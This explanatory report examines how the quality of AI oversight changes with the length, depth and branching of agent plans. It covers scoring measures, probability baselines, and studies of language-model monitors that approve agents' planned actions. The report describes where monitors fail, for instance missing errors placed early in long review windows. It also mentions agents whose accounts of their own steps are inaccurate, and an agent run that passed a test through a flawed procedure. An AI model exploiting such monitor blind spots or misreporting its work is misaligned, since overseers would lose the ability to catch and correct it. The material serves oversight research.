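# How oversight quality changes with the depth and branching of agent plans

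## What makes an agent's plan deep or wide, and how is a review of it scored?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code interpreter, a web browser or a company's databases, so that it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. The agent breaks a goal into smaller goals and those into actions, and sometimes hands parts of the work to other agents. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the people who deploy agents often want a reviewer, either a person or a second model, to judge the plan or the finished work. Plans can grow in more than one direction, and how their growth affects the quality of review is an empirical question.

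### The shape of a plan

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old system to a new one. The agent might draw up this plan:

```
Move the customer records to the new system
├── Move the contact details
│   ├── 1. Export the contacts from the old system
│   ├── 2. Merge duplicate customers
│   └── 3. Load the contacts into the new system
├── Move the order history
│   ├── 4. Export the orders
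│   ├── 5. Convert the dates to the new format
│   └── 6. Load the orders, attaching each to its customer
└── Move the unpaid invoices
    ├── 7. Export the invoices
    ├── 8. Convert the amounts to one currency
    └── 9. Load the invoices, attaching each to its order
```

This is a plan tree, with the goal at the root, subgoals below it, and executable steps, called leaf steps, at the ends. Its length is the number of leaf steps, here nine. Its branching factor is the number of parts each goal or subgoal divides into, here always three; a plan with a large branching factor is wide. Its depth is the number of levels between the goal and the leaf steps, here one. If step 8 had to be split into smaller steps (find the exchange rate, decide which day's rate applies, multiply), it would become a subgoal, and that branch would have a depth of two.

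In a regular tree with branching factor b and d levels of subgoals, the length is N = b^(d+1), so deepening a plan changes its length, its branching factor or both. A plan of 64 steps can be a flat list (d = 0), eight subgoals of eight steps each (d = 1), a tree that divides by four at every level (d = 2), or one that divides by two (d = 5). *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a mathematical study of how much information survives in a tree of agents, uses the same tree but measures depth in layers of branching. A flat plan therefore has depth one in that paper, and the paper's depths are all one higher than those used here.

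One step depends on another when it needs the other's result. Step 3 depends on step 2, which depends on step 1, all within one branch. But step 6 also depends on step 3, because each order must be attached to a customer, and the tree does not show that link. Steps 1, 4 and 7 depend on no other step, so three agents could run them at once. A reviewer who checks each branch separately can find them all sound and still miss that the orders will load before the customers exist.

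*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) counts a plan as hierarchical only if lower tasks serve their parent subgoal and their outputs feed upward, so a flat sequence grouped under phase labels does not qualify. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) have an ordered list of subgoals and turn each one into clicks and searches, which makes a tree of depth one. By contrast, *Learning with Challenges* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, uses "depth" for the total number of steps and "breadth" for the number of apps involved, so a result about depth in that paper is a result about length.

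Older work on automated planning studied such trees formally, as hierarchical task networks. Verifying a plan there means checking whether the tasks in a network can be decomposed and ordered to match a given sequence of actions. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) proves that this is NP-hard (no efficient general method exists unless P = NP) even when the network is only a set of independent chains with nothing left to decompose. A reviewer of an agent's plan must also judge whether the actions would serve the goal.

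The trees that agents build in practice have mostly been shallow. He examined 7,244 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found that 7.8% started a sub-agent, a second agent that works on a delegated part of the task. When a session delegated, it started 1.49 sub-agents at a time on average, and no sub-agent had sub-agents of its own. Length varied far more. The median session took in 22 tool results with Claude Code and 40 with Codex, while the longest 1% took in more than 815 and 2,618, respectively. Newer modes built for parallel work produce wider trees. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code's main agent, while rebuilding a tool for biological sequences, handed 22 commands to 20 sub-agents in a single batch. That tree is very wide but no deeper than the customer-records plan.

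### What the reviewer sees

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The errors a reviewer can see depend on which part of that gap they review.

A reviewer who reads the plan before execution can stop an error before it does harm. At step 2 above, for example, the reviewer can ask what rule the agent will use to decide that two customers are the same. But the reviewer doesn't yet have observations, the results that the environment returns after each action. The reviewer can't know whether the old system holds two different people called Maria Lopez until step 1 has run.

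The transcript, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, contains those observations. A reviewer reading it could notice that the two merged entries had different dates of birth. But transcripts can be long. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities.

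Checking the resulting artefact, such as a database, a file or a change to a program, is much quicker, and an automatic test can often do it. But the artefact shows little of how the agent made it. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. It used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the run counted as a pass until the team looked at the procedure. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in the process in 36.9% of the successful runs it studied.

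Finally, a reviewer may get a summary of the plan, the transcript or the artefact. A summary saves reading time by leaving things out, but the reviewer cannot tell from the summary alone whether the omissions matter. For example, "Merged 214 duplicate customers" would be a true summary of step 2 but would not mention Maria Lopez. Summaries written by the agent are a further concern, because Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own steps often prove inaccurate or incomplete.

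### Scoring the verdicts

The simplest verdict a reviewer can give is to accept or reject. The catch rate is the share of flawed items the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound items rejected. Informedness, or J, is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. It is 0 for a reviewer whose verdicts carry no information about which items are flawed, and 1 for a reviewer who rejects every flawed item and accepts every sound one.

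*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows why the subtraction matters. Its experiment used mathematics problems, so it is evidence about the scoring measures but not about length, depth or branching. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers: the same model, a model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), and a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical reviewer who rejects everything.

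| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 85% | 35% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 56% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 4% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Rejects everything | 48 | 52 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The imaginary reviewer has the highest catch rate, followed by the same-model reviewer. But when the first model revised its rejected answers, only gpt-oss-20b's reviews produced a statistically significant gain, from 52 correct answers to 64. Self-review raised the total to 58, which could be chance. Self-review also rejected 18 correct answers. The first model left 15 of them unchanged, and the three it changed all became wrong, so self-review might have done real damage if the model had acted on more of these rejections. The figures come from a small pilot, and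 they probably understate gpt-oss-20b's catch rate, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

The two better reviewers have almost the same J but behave quite differently. J misses this difference because it gives the rates of missed flaws and needless rejections equal weight. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that vet an agent's actions in advance, gives a more general score, the catch rate minus w times the false rejection rate. The weight w is (1 − π)c_FR / (π c_miss), where π is the share of items that are flawed, and c_FR and c_miss are how bad a false rejection and a miss are. J is the case w = 1, which arises, for example, when one plan in ten is flawed and a miss is nine times as bad as a false rejection. If misses were bad enough to lower w to 0.1, the same-model reviewer in the table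 would score 0.82 and gpt-oss-20b would score 0.56.

More familiar measures have a worse defect, because they shift with the share of flawed items in the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the rest. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, by 90% to 85%, though a judge who flagged nothing would score 92%. A has the higher J, by 0.61 to 0.49. The paper also shows that the gap a judge reports between two rates of flawed items is the true gap multiplied by J. If one agent produces flawed plans 10% of the time and another 30%, a reviewer with a J of 0.5 will report a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

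### Finding the faulty step

Detection is the judgment that a plan or run contains an error, which is enough to reject it. Repair usually also requires localisation, the separate skill of identifying the step where the error entered. In the customer-records plan, the error becomes visible at step 6, when one Maria Lopez is assigned another's orders. Rerunning step 6 would not fix it, because the mistake happened at step 2.

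*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines this precisely with a counterfactual. A step in a failed run contains a decisive error if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged and the rest unfolding correctly, would have made the run succeed. The critical error is the earliest such step. This definition covers only failed runs, so it doesn't apply to the fruit-fly run, which passed. *OpenClawBench* (2026) instead has annotators mark the earliest point at which stepping in could plausibly have prevented the later trouble, which may come well before any visible symptom. When the automatic diagnosis tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) goes wrong, it often picks the later step at which a flawed early plan first shows in code or tool use.

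Localisation scores depend on how close a guess must be to the correct step. On one set of failed runs, the tool in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), using the older model GPT-4o, named the exact step 30% of the time and came within three steps 50% of the time. The looser standard is easier to meet by chance in short transcripts. A random guess in a 20-step transcript hits the exact step 5% of the time and lands within three steps 32% of the time, but in a 100-step transcript those rates fall to 1% and 7%. A localisation score can therefore fall as transcripts get longer, even if the reviewer is just as skilled. Good test data are also scarce. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that automatic tests can collect failed runs cheaply, but marking the decisive step requires expensive experts.

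### Why length, width and depth are hard to isolate

Comparing reviewers' performance on real plans of different sizes can mislead, because long plans differ from short ones in other ways too. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones, whatever the plan's length. If four in five short plans come from easy tasks and four in five long plans come from hard ones, the reviewer will catch 74% of flaws in short plans and 56% in long ones, an 18-point drop that length did not cause. This confounding affects most of the evidence on oversight of agents.

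The runs themselves show how badly step count can mislead, even before anyone reviews them. In the 1,000 transcripts of *AgentProcessBench* (2026), harder tasks took more steps, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four task sets. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern in 9,374 transcripts from 19 coding agents on 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. This second comparison is also confounded, because it compares different agents, and the stronger agents may be the ones that check their work for longer. It still rules out reading the first pattern as the effect of length.

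Better statistics on the same kind of data will not settle the matter. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves researchers usually fit to agents' success against task length cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, even when they seem to show it falling. One remedy is to run the same task at two lengths and compare the steps that both versions share. In four such experiments, agents asked for twice as many steps did worse on the shared first steps. However, the longer version also had longer lists in the prompt, and these accounted for the largest part of the estimated effect. Studies of reviewers have the same problem because, as Han and colleagues note, the length of natural transcripts varies together with difficulty, type of error and position of the error.

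Width has a similar problem. In the runs that Li and colleagues collected from three coding agents, the average number of sub-agents rose from 6.7 on easy tasks to 7.5 on medium and 15.8 on hard ones. One benchmark, LoopsBench, supplied 15% of the hard tasks but 63% of the sub-agents created on them. Comparing wide runs with narrow ones in this collection would therefore largely mean comparing LoopsBench with the other benchmarks. Natural data is even less useful for studying depth, because sessions like those in He's collection contain no nested delegation.

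Most studies therefore vary length, a few vary width, and very few vary depth while holding the number of steps fixed. A direct test of depth would present the same nine steps both as a flat list and as a tree, with the same flaw planted in the same step. It would also pair each flawed version with a sound one to measure false rejections. This test would still change the branching factor along with the depth, because the list puts all nine steps directly under one goal, while the tree divides them among three subgoals.

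## How much should errors grow with plan size even if the reviewer never gets worse?

A larger plan has more flaws a reviewer could miss and more sound parts a reviewer could wrongly object to. Reviews of larger plans should therefore go wrong more often, even if the reviewer judges each part as well as before. A higher error rate on larger plans shows that the reviewer got worse only if it exceeds this expected increase, or baseline. The baseline can be calculated using simple probability and a few assumed rates, which are illustrative here, not measured.

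### More parts, more chances

Every goal, subgoal and step in a plan tree is a node. A regular tree with branching factor b and depth d has n = (b^(d+2) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes. The customer-records plan, with b = 3 and d = 1, has 13: the goal, three subgoals and nine steps. If each step became a subgoal with three steps of its own, the plan would have a depth of two and 40 nodes. Splitting the steps again in the same way would give it a depth of three and 121 nodes.

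Suppose each of a plan's n nodes has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of flawed nodes, raises a false alarm at 2% of sound ones, and rejects the plan if any node looks wrong, and that all these events are independent. A node then holds a missed flaw with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the chance of at least one missed flaw in the plan is 1 − 0.999^n. The reviewer rejects a sound plan if it raises a false alarm at any node, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^n.

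| Depth | Nodes | Plan contains a flaw | Reviewer misses at least one flaw | Reviewer rejects a sound plan | J for a plan with one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12% | 1.3% | 23% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 40 | 33% | 3.9% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 121 | 70% | 11% | 91% | 0.08 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. False alarms cause most of the errors, because the reviewer looks at 99 sound nodes for every flawed one. When the reviewer misses a flaw, it often rejects the plan anyway because of a false alarm elsewhere. At 40 nodes, the reviewer accepts 31% of plans, and 4% of those contain a flaw. At 121 nodes, it accepts 3% of plans, and 12% of those contain a flaw.

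The last column compares a sound plan with the same plan after one flaw has entered it. Write c for the catch rate at a node and f for the false alarm rate. The reviewer accepts the sound plan with probability (1 − f)^n. To accept the flawed one, the reviewer must miss the flaw and raise no false alarm at the other n − 1 nodes, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − f)^(n−1). J is the difference between the two:

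J = (1 − f)^n − (1 − c)(1 − f)^(n−1) = (c − f)(1 − f)^(n−1)

The gap between the reviewer's catch rate on flawed plans and its false-alarm rate on sound ones is 0.88 for a single node, and it halves with about every 34 nodes added. The catch rate for the whole plan rises from 90% at one node to 99% at 121, because false alarms on sound nodes lead the reviewer to reject a flawed plan even when it misses the flaw. A study that reported only catch rates would make the reviewer appear to improve as plans grew.

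Only the false-alarm rate f appears in the term raised to a power, so reducing false alarms helps a reviewer of large plans far more than improving detection. At 121 nodes, catching every flaw would raise J from 0.08 to just 0.09, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 0.80. To reject no more than 10% of sound plans, a reviewer can raise a false alarm on at most one sound node in 380 when plans have 40 nodes, and one in about 1,150 when they have 121.

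The steep fall in J comes from giving one verdict on the whole plan. A reviewer who sent individual nodes back would raise an average of 0.8 false alarms on a sound plan of 40 nodes and 2.4 on one of 121. The larger plan would make more work for the agent, but the average share of nodes wrongly sent back would still be 2%.

### A fixed amount of attention

These figures assume that the reviewer checks each node as carefully in a large plan as in a small one. With a branching factor of three, each added level then roughly triples the review time. A reviewer might instead have a fixed total time and divide it equally among the nodes. Search theory, the study of how to look for things such as lost ships, can model the chance of finding a flaw at a node as 1 − exp(−kt), where t is the time spent there and k is how quickly the reviewer finds flaws. Each further minute has the same chance of exposing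 a flaw that is still unnoticed, so each adds less than the one before to the overall chance of finding it.

If the reviewer catches 90% of flaws at 40 nodes, then kt is 2.30. At 121 nodes, with the same total time, each node gets a third as much time, so kt falls to 0.76 and the catch rate per node falls to 53%. The chance of missing at least one flaw is then 43%, compared with 11% if the reviewer still caught 90%. To restore the 90% catch rate, the reviewer needs three times the total time. To bring the chance of a missed flaw back to the smaller plan's 4%, the reviewer needs about four and a half times the total time, because each node must be checked more carefully than in the smaller plan.

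It is less clear how haste affects false alarms. If the hurried reviewer still raises them at 2% of sound nodes, J at 121 nodes is 0.05. But if false alarms occur at a fixed rate per minute of scrutiny, the reviewer would reject 55% of sound plans at either size, and J would fall only from 0.40 to 0.24. We would need to measure false rejections at different plan lengths to tell which assumption is right.

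### What depth adds to the count

Depth affects review in ways that can't be measured by counting nodes. Suppose the company in the example wants to collect its unpaid invoices through the old system. Then the subgoal "Move the unpaid invoices" is wrong, and so are steps 7, 8 and 9, however well they would carry it out. A reviewer who looked only at step 9 would see no problem. To judge it properly, the reviewer has to read it together with the subgoal and the goal above it.

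A flaw at a node spoils that node and everything below it. Averaged over all nodes, one flaw spoils 3.6 nodes in the 40-node tree and 4.5 in the 121-node tree. The amount of reading grows in the same way. A reviewer who rereads the chain of parents before judging each node makes 142 readings for 40 nodes and 547 for 121, so the reading nearly quadruples while the plan triples. With a fixed total time, the catch rate at 121 nodes would be 45% instead of 53%. A reviewer who works down one branch at a time and remembers the parents will do better.

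Dividing review time equally among the nodes is also a poor choice for a deep plan. To minimise the number of nodes spoiled by missed flaws, the extra time given to a node should grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes at or below it. In the 121-node plan, with the same total time as before, a reviewer using the best allocation catches 98% of flaws in the three top subgoals, 78% in the lowest subgoals and only 12% in the leaf steps. The expected number of spoiled nodes per plan falls from 2.6 to 1.1. This calculation treats all spoiled nodes as equally harmful, which is a bad assumption when a single leaf step can delete a database.

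### Do errors arrive independently?

The independence assumption is the easiest to doubt. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested it on the agents' side. The study used nine models, most now several generations old, and four synthetic tasks that a program could check exactly. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents that made an error rarely recovered.

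One of the tasks had agents follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every hop. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight hops. If hops failed independently and at the same rate, it would succeed in about 76% of runs with sixteen hops, but it succeeded in 13%. The success rates for this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 runs, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

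Accuracy can fall for two reasons. In a task that tracks account balances, one wrong balance makes the later ones wrong even if the agent makes no new mistake. An agent might also make new mistakes because it has made old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two by having models keep a running sum and scoring each addition on its own, whether or not the earlier total was right. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. On this evidence, agents built on reasoning models may still carry old errors forward but be less likely to make new ones because of them.

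Deviations cluster in more realistic work too. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied 22 models on 108 tasks with tools such as email and spreadsheets, comparing each model's successful and failed runs at the same task. Lee called a tool off-path if it was not among those that most of the successful runs used. One off-path call raised the next call's chance of being off-path by 22.7 percentage points, against an average rate of 18.1%. An off-path call isn't necessarily an error, however. Agents also retried a failed tool about 47% of the time, which could account for some of the clustering.

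Successful and failed runs in that study used the usual tools to a similar extent for the first half of the run. Lee takes this as evidence against a single early wrong turn. By contrast, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the earliest fault that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through. Its visible symptom came much later. Both findings could be right, since an agent that invents a fact at the start may go on calling the usual tools. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An early fault of this kind resembles a wrong subgoal near the root more than an isolated slip in a leaf step. However, none of these four studies, which are all about length,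 varied depth or branching.

### Which way correlation moves the baseline

When errors cause further errors, the total number of flaws rises, so every kind of missed flaw becomes more likely than the baseline implies. Recovery has the opposite effect. In a model by Wang and colleagues, at each step an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs are still going if the agent cannot recover, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing its error at each step. A plan reviewed before execution does not benefit from this recovery, because the agent has not yet made any observations that could correct it.

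The effect is milder if flaws cluster but their average rate doesn't rise. Suppose a flaw in one node raises the chance of a flaw in the next by 23 percentage points, about the size of Lee's effect, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The share of 121-node plans with any flaw then falls from 70% to 61%, but the flawed plans have more flaws on average.

The reviewer's errors can also cluster, and when false alarms do, the formula for J can be far too pessimistic. Suppose half of all plans are written in a style that draws false alarms at 4% of sound nodes, and the other half draw none. The average is still 2%, but the reviewer rejects about 50% of sound 121-node plans instead of 91%, and J is 0.45 instead of 0.08.

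Correlated misses make it less likely that a reviewer misses at least one flaw, but more likely that the reviewer misses all of them. Correlation also matters for a second check, because its value depends on how often it misses what the first check missed, as Wang and colleagues point out. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 5% if the second misses half of what got past the first. An error that spreads through a subtree should give a reviewer many chances to notice it, but those chances help little if one mistaken belief makes all the affected nodes look right.

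Differences between tasks produce a similar illusion in studies of agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, to propose that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis seemed to show the risk falling as a task went on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can create that appearance, as Ord noted in the first paper. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and half carry 5%, the average risk is 3% at the first step but only about 1.5% after 50, because most of the runs still going are on easy tasks.

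METR's data show signs of such a mixture. Zhao notes that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Yet in one of Zhao's paired-length experiments, the same six steps failed 1.8% of the time when they ended a 24-step task and 13.4% of the time when the task continued to step 48. Across a mixed set of plans, a reviewer's errors could likewise grow more slowly than the baseline even while the reviewer gets worse at judging any given step.

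## What happens when a reviewer reads more planned actions at once?

In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested whether reviewers get worse as they read more. The reviewers were language models that approve or reject an agent's planned actions before they run. To isolate the effect of reading more, the researchers kept the error the same and varied the review unit, the number of planned actions that the reviewer judges at once. All the plans were flat sequences, so the results concern length rather than depth or branching.

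### The twin plans

Each test begins with a correct plan for a task, such as exchanging an item for a customer. The researchers pick one write, meaning an action that changes a record, and replace it with a wrong one. In separate calls, the reviewer judges the correct and flawed plans in windows of one, two, three, five and eight actions. Every window ends at that write, so the error in the flawed plan is the same and comes last at every length.

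The actions in a window have not run yet, so the reviewer can't see their results. If the window holds only the write, the reviewer can read what every earlier lookup returned. If it holds eight actions, the reviewer sees the seven that lead up to the write but not what they returned. A wider window therefore gives the reviewer more actions to judge and less evidence to judge them with, as it would in any system that reviews plans in batches.

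The researchers kept only wrong writes that the database accepted, so a format check could not have caught them. A fifth of these writes changed another customer's records. Half got a detail wrong, for example by exchanging the right item for a variant the customer had not asked for. The rest made changes that nobody had requested. To discourage needless rejections, the researchers told reviewers to name a specific fault and not to object merely because a plan looked unfinished.

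The test cases came from two benchmarks. One simulates a shop's customer service ("retail" below), and the other, AppWorld, has agents operate several simulated apps. Retail supplied 200 flawed cases but only 31 sound ones, drawn from 17 tasks, because few of its plans have seven actions before a write. AppWorld supplied 190 flawed and 200 sound cases. Six models reviewed the cases.

### More rejections of everything

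The table gives the retail results for Llama-3.3-70B, the study's main reviewer, and for Claude Opus 4.8, its most accurate one.

| Actions in window | Llama: catch rate | Llama: false rejection rate | Llama: J | Opus: catch rate | Opus: false rejection rate | Opus: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
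| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |

Llama's catch rate was highest with eight actions, but at that length it also rejected 29 of the 31 sound windows, and its verdicts carried almost no information. The other five models rejected all the sound retail windows at that length. In both domains, every model had its highest J at one or two actions, and Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at one. J fell less in AppWorld, where Opus went from 0.658 at one action to 0.289 at eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.465 to 0.199.

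Llama's improvement from one action to two may be a quirk. When reviewing a single write action, it often reported mismatches that didn't exist. It once rejected an exchange for a difference between the requested and proposed items, though the two lists were identical. Nobody has explained why adding meaningless filler to the one-action prompts cut its false rejections from 41.9% to 22.6%.

### Did the reviewers do worse than the baseline?

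The independence baseline predicts some of this decline even if reviewers stay equally skilled. The next table applies the baseline to each model's false rejection rate for single actions and compares the prediction with the model's actual results.

| Reviewer | Retail: 1 action | Retail: 8, predicted | Retail: 8, measured | AppWorld: 1 action | AppWorld: 8, predicted | AppWorld: 8, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
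| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9% | 99% | 93.5% | 32.0% | 95% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.5% | 41% | 100% | 34.0% | 96% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.9% | 67% | 100% | 43.5% | 99% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.7% | 77% | 100% | 58.5% | >99% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 23% | 100% | 31.0% | 95% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 56% | 100% | 53.0% | >99% | 79.0% |

In retail, five of the six models rejected far more sound windows than the baseline predicts, while in AppWorld all six rejected fewer. J was likewise lower than predicted in retail and higher in AppWorld. At eight actions, Opus's J was 0 in retail, where the baseline predicts about 0.76, and 0.289 in AppWorld, where it predicts about 0.05.

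The comparison is rough because the one-action rates come entirely from writes, while the longer windows also contain many lookups, which reviewers were instructed to accept readily. False alarms also probably cluster within a plan. Both problems make the predictions too high. That could explain why the AppWorld rates fell below the predictions, but it makes it more striking that the retail rates exceeded them. Opus's 3.2% is also uncertain because it is one rejection in 31. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, but even that would predict only 76% at eight actions. The retail reviewers therefore did get worse at judging sound plans, but the rise in false rejections in AppWorld is not evidence that reviewers there did.

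### Missing results

The reviewers' stated reasons suggest that they reject sound plans with more actions partly because they think evidence or results are missing. In retail, Llama gave this reason in 26% of its false rejections when it read one or two actions, and in 59% when it read five or eight.

Han and colleagues tested this explanation by running the correct plans and showing Llama the results of every action in the window before the final write. They also tried replacing the real results with either meaningless filler of the same length or predictions by another model, Qwen2.5-14B.

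| What Llama saw in place of the missing results (retail) | Catch rate, 8 actions | False rejection rate, 8 actions | J, 8 actions | J, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.108 |
| Filler | 98.5% | 90.3% | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| Predicted results | 98.5% | 90.3% | 0.082 | 0.299 |
| Real results | 78.0% | 29.0% | 0.490 | 0.450 |

With the real results, Llama judged eight actions better than it judged one. The amount of text can't be the explanation, because the eight-action prompts were shorter than the one-action prompts, at about 3,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read) against 4,900. When the researchers padded them to equal length with inert text, Llama rejected 96.8% of the sound windows.

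A reviewer can't see the real results of planned actions before they run, and predicted results did not help when the reviewer read eight actions at once. The predictions matched 63% of the real values in two-action windows but only 6.5% in eight-action windows.

The instructions probably account for part of the effect. Reviewers had to stop at any action that depended on the result of an earlier one in the same window, and could approve a write only if every important identifier in it appeared in an observed result. In the sound eight-action retail windows, 41% of the identifiers and similar values used before the final write came from results that the reviewer could not see, so a reviewer who followed the rules had to reject some of these windows. But the rules don't seem to explain the whole effect. Among 12 sound cases without such hidden values, Llama rejected one when it read two actions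 at once and 11 when it read eight, although the check for hidden values did not cover the final write itself.

In AppWorld, missing results explain less of the rise in false rejections. Supplying them removed only 38% of that rise and raised J at eight actions from 0.185 to 0.349. One reason may be that 44% of AppWorld actions return nothing, so there were fewer results to supply. But at eight actions, filler in the results field helped about as much as the real results, so the results' content can't have mattered much.

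Other studies suggest that reading more items at once does not in itself make a model stricter or less accurate. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five small models graded 25 unrelated items in one prompt. Reshuffling the batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on two of the three tasks, yet the models separated good items from bad almost as well as when they graded one at a time. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), several models labeled tweets more accurately in larger batches. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging several criteria in one call did lower accuracy in seven of eight settings, but the smaller of the two models became more permissive. Unlike Han and colleagues' longer windows, none of these batches hid evidence about an item.

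Reviews of finished runs, where the reviewer can see the results, fit the same explanation. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), models that judged completed computer tasks tended to do better on longer runs. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a reviewer that read retail runs to the end rejected 61% of the faulty ones and 17% of the correct ones, a J of 0.43. The support is weak because neither study varied run length while holding the error fixed.

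### Errors in the middle of a window

Putting the error last makes reviewers look better at checking long windows than they are. In a smaller set of retail cases, moving the error from the last of eight actions to the fourth cut Qwen2.5-14B's catch rate from 100% to 23.7%, Qwen2.5-72B's from 100% to 70%, and Llama's from 97% to 88%. In AppWorld, Qwen2.5-14B missed every error placed in the first of eight actions.

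A model that rejects every sound eight-action window can still miss an error in one, probably because reviewers reported how many leading actions they accepted. A reviewer who objected only to the eighth action would have let a faulty fourth one run. Averaged over the positions tested, Qwen2.5-14B's catch rate minus its false rejection rate is −0.37. This somewhat understates the model's performance, since a catch counts only if it comes in time, while a false rejection counts anywhere in the window. Even so, a batch reviewer that mainly inspects the end of each batch leaves most of the plan unchecked.

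### Attempts at repair

Longer windows made reviewers more suspicious, but also worse at telling flawed windows from sound ones, so raising the threshold for rejection would not be enough to solve the problem. The researchers asked each model for a probability of error and measured how often a flawed window scored higher than a sound one. Guessing would give 50%. In retail, as windows grew from two actions to eight, this rate fell for every model, from 81% to 61% for Llama and from 99% to 79% for Opus. Even the best possible threshold gave Llama a J of only 0.205 at eight actions.

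Recalibration worked better in AppWorld, where Opus scored 87% at both lengths. With a threshold chosen on other tasks, its J at eight actions was 0.586, compared with 0.672 at one action, a difference that could be due to chance. The same procedure closed 50% of the gap for Llama, 17% for Qwen2.5-14B and 5% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Training on short windows did not carry over to long ones. On unfamiliar retail tasks, Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on windows of one and two actions reached a J of 0.620 at one action but 0.040 at eight. When the training included every length, it reached 0.690 at one action and 0.625 at eight. The model can learn to review eight actions, but it needs examples of that length. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that models of this kind can learn to check long plans from short ones in certain restricted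 planning problems, and that the guarantee does not extend to plans in general.

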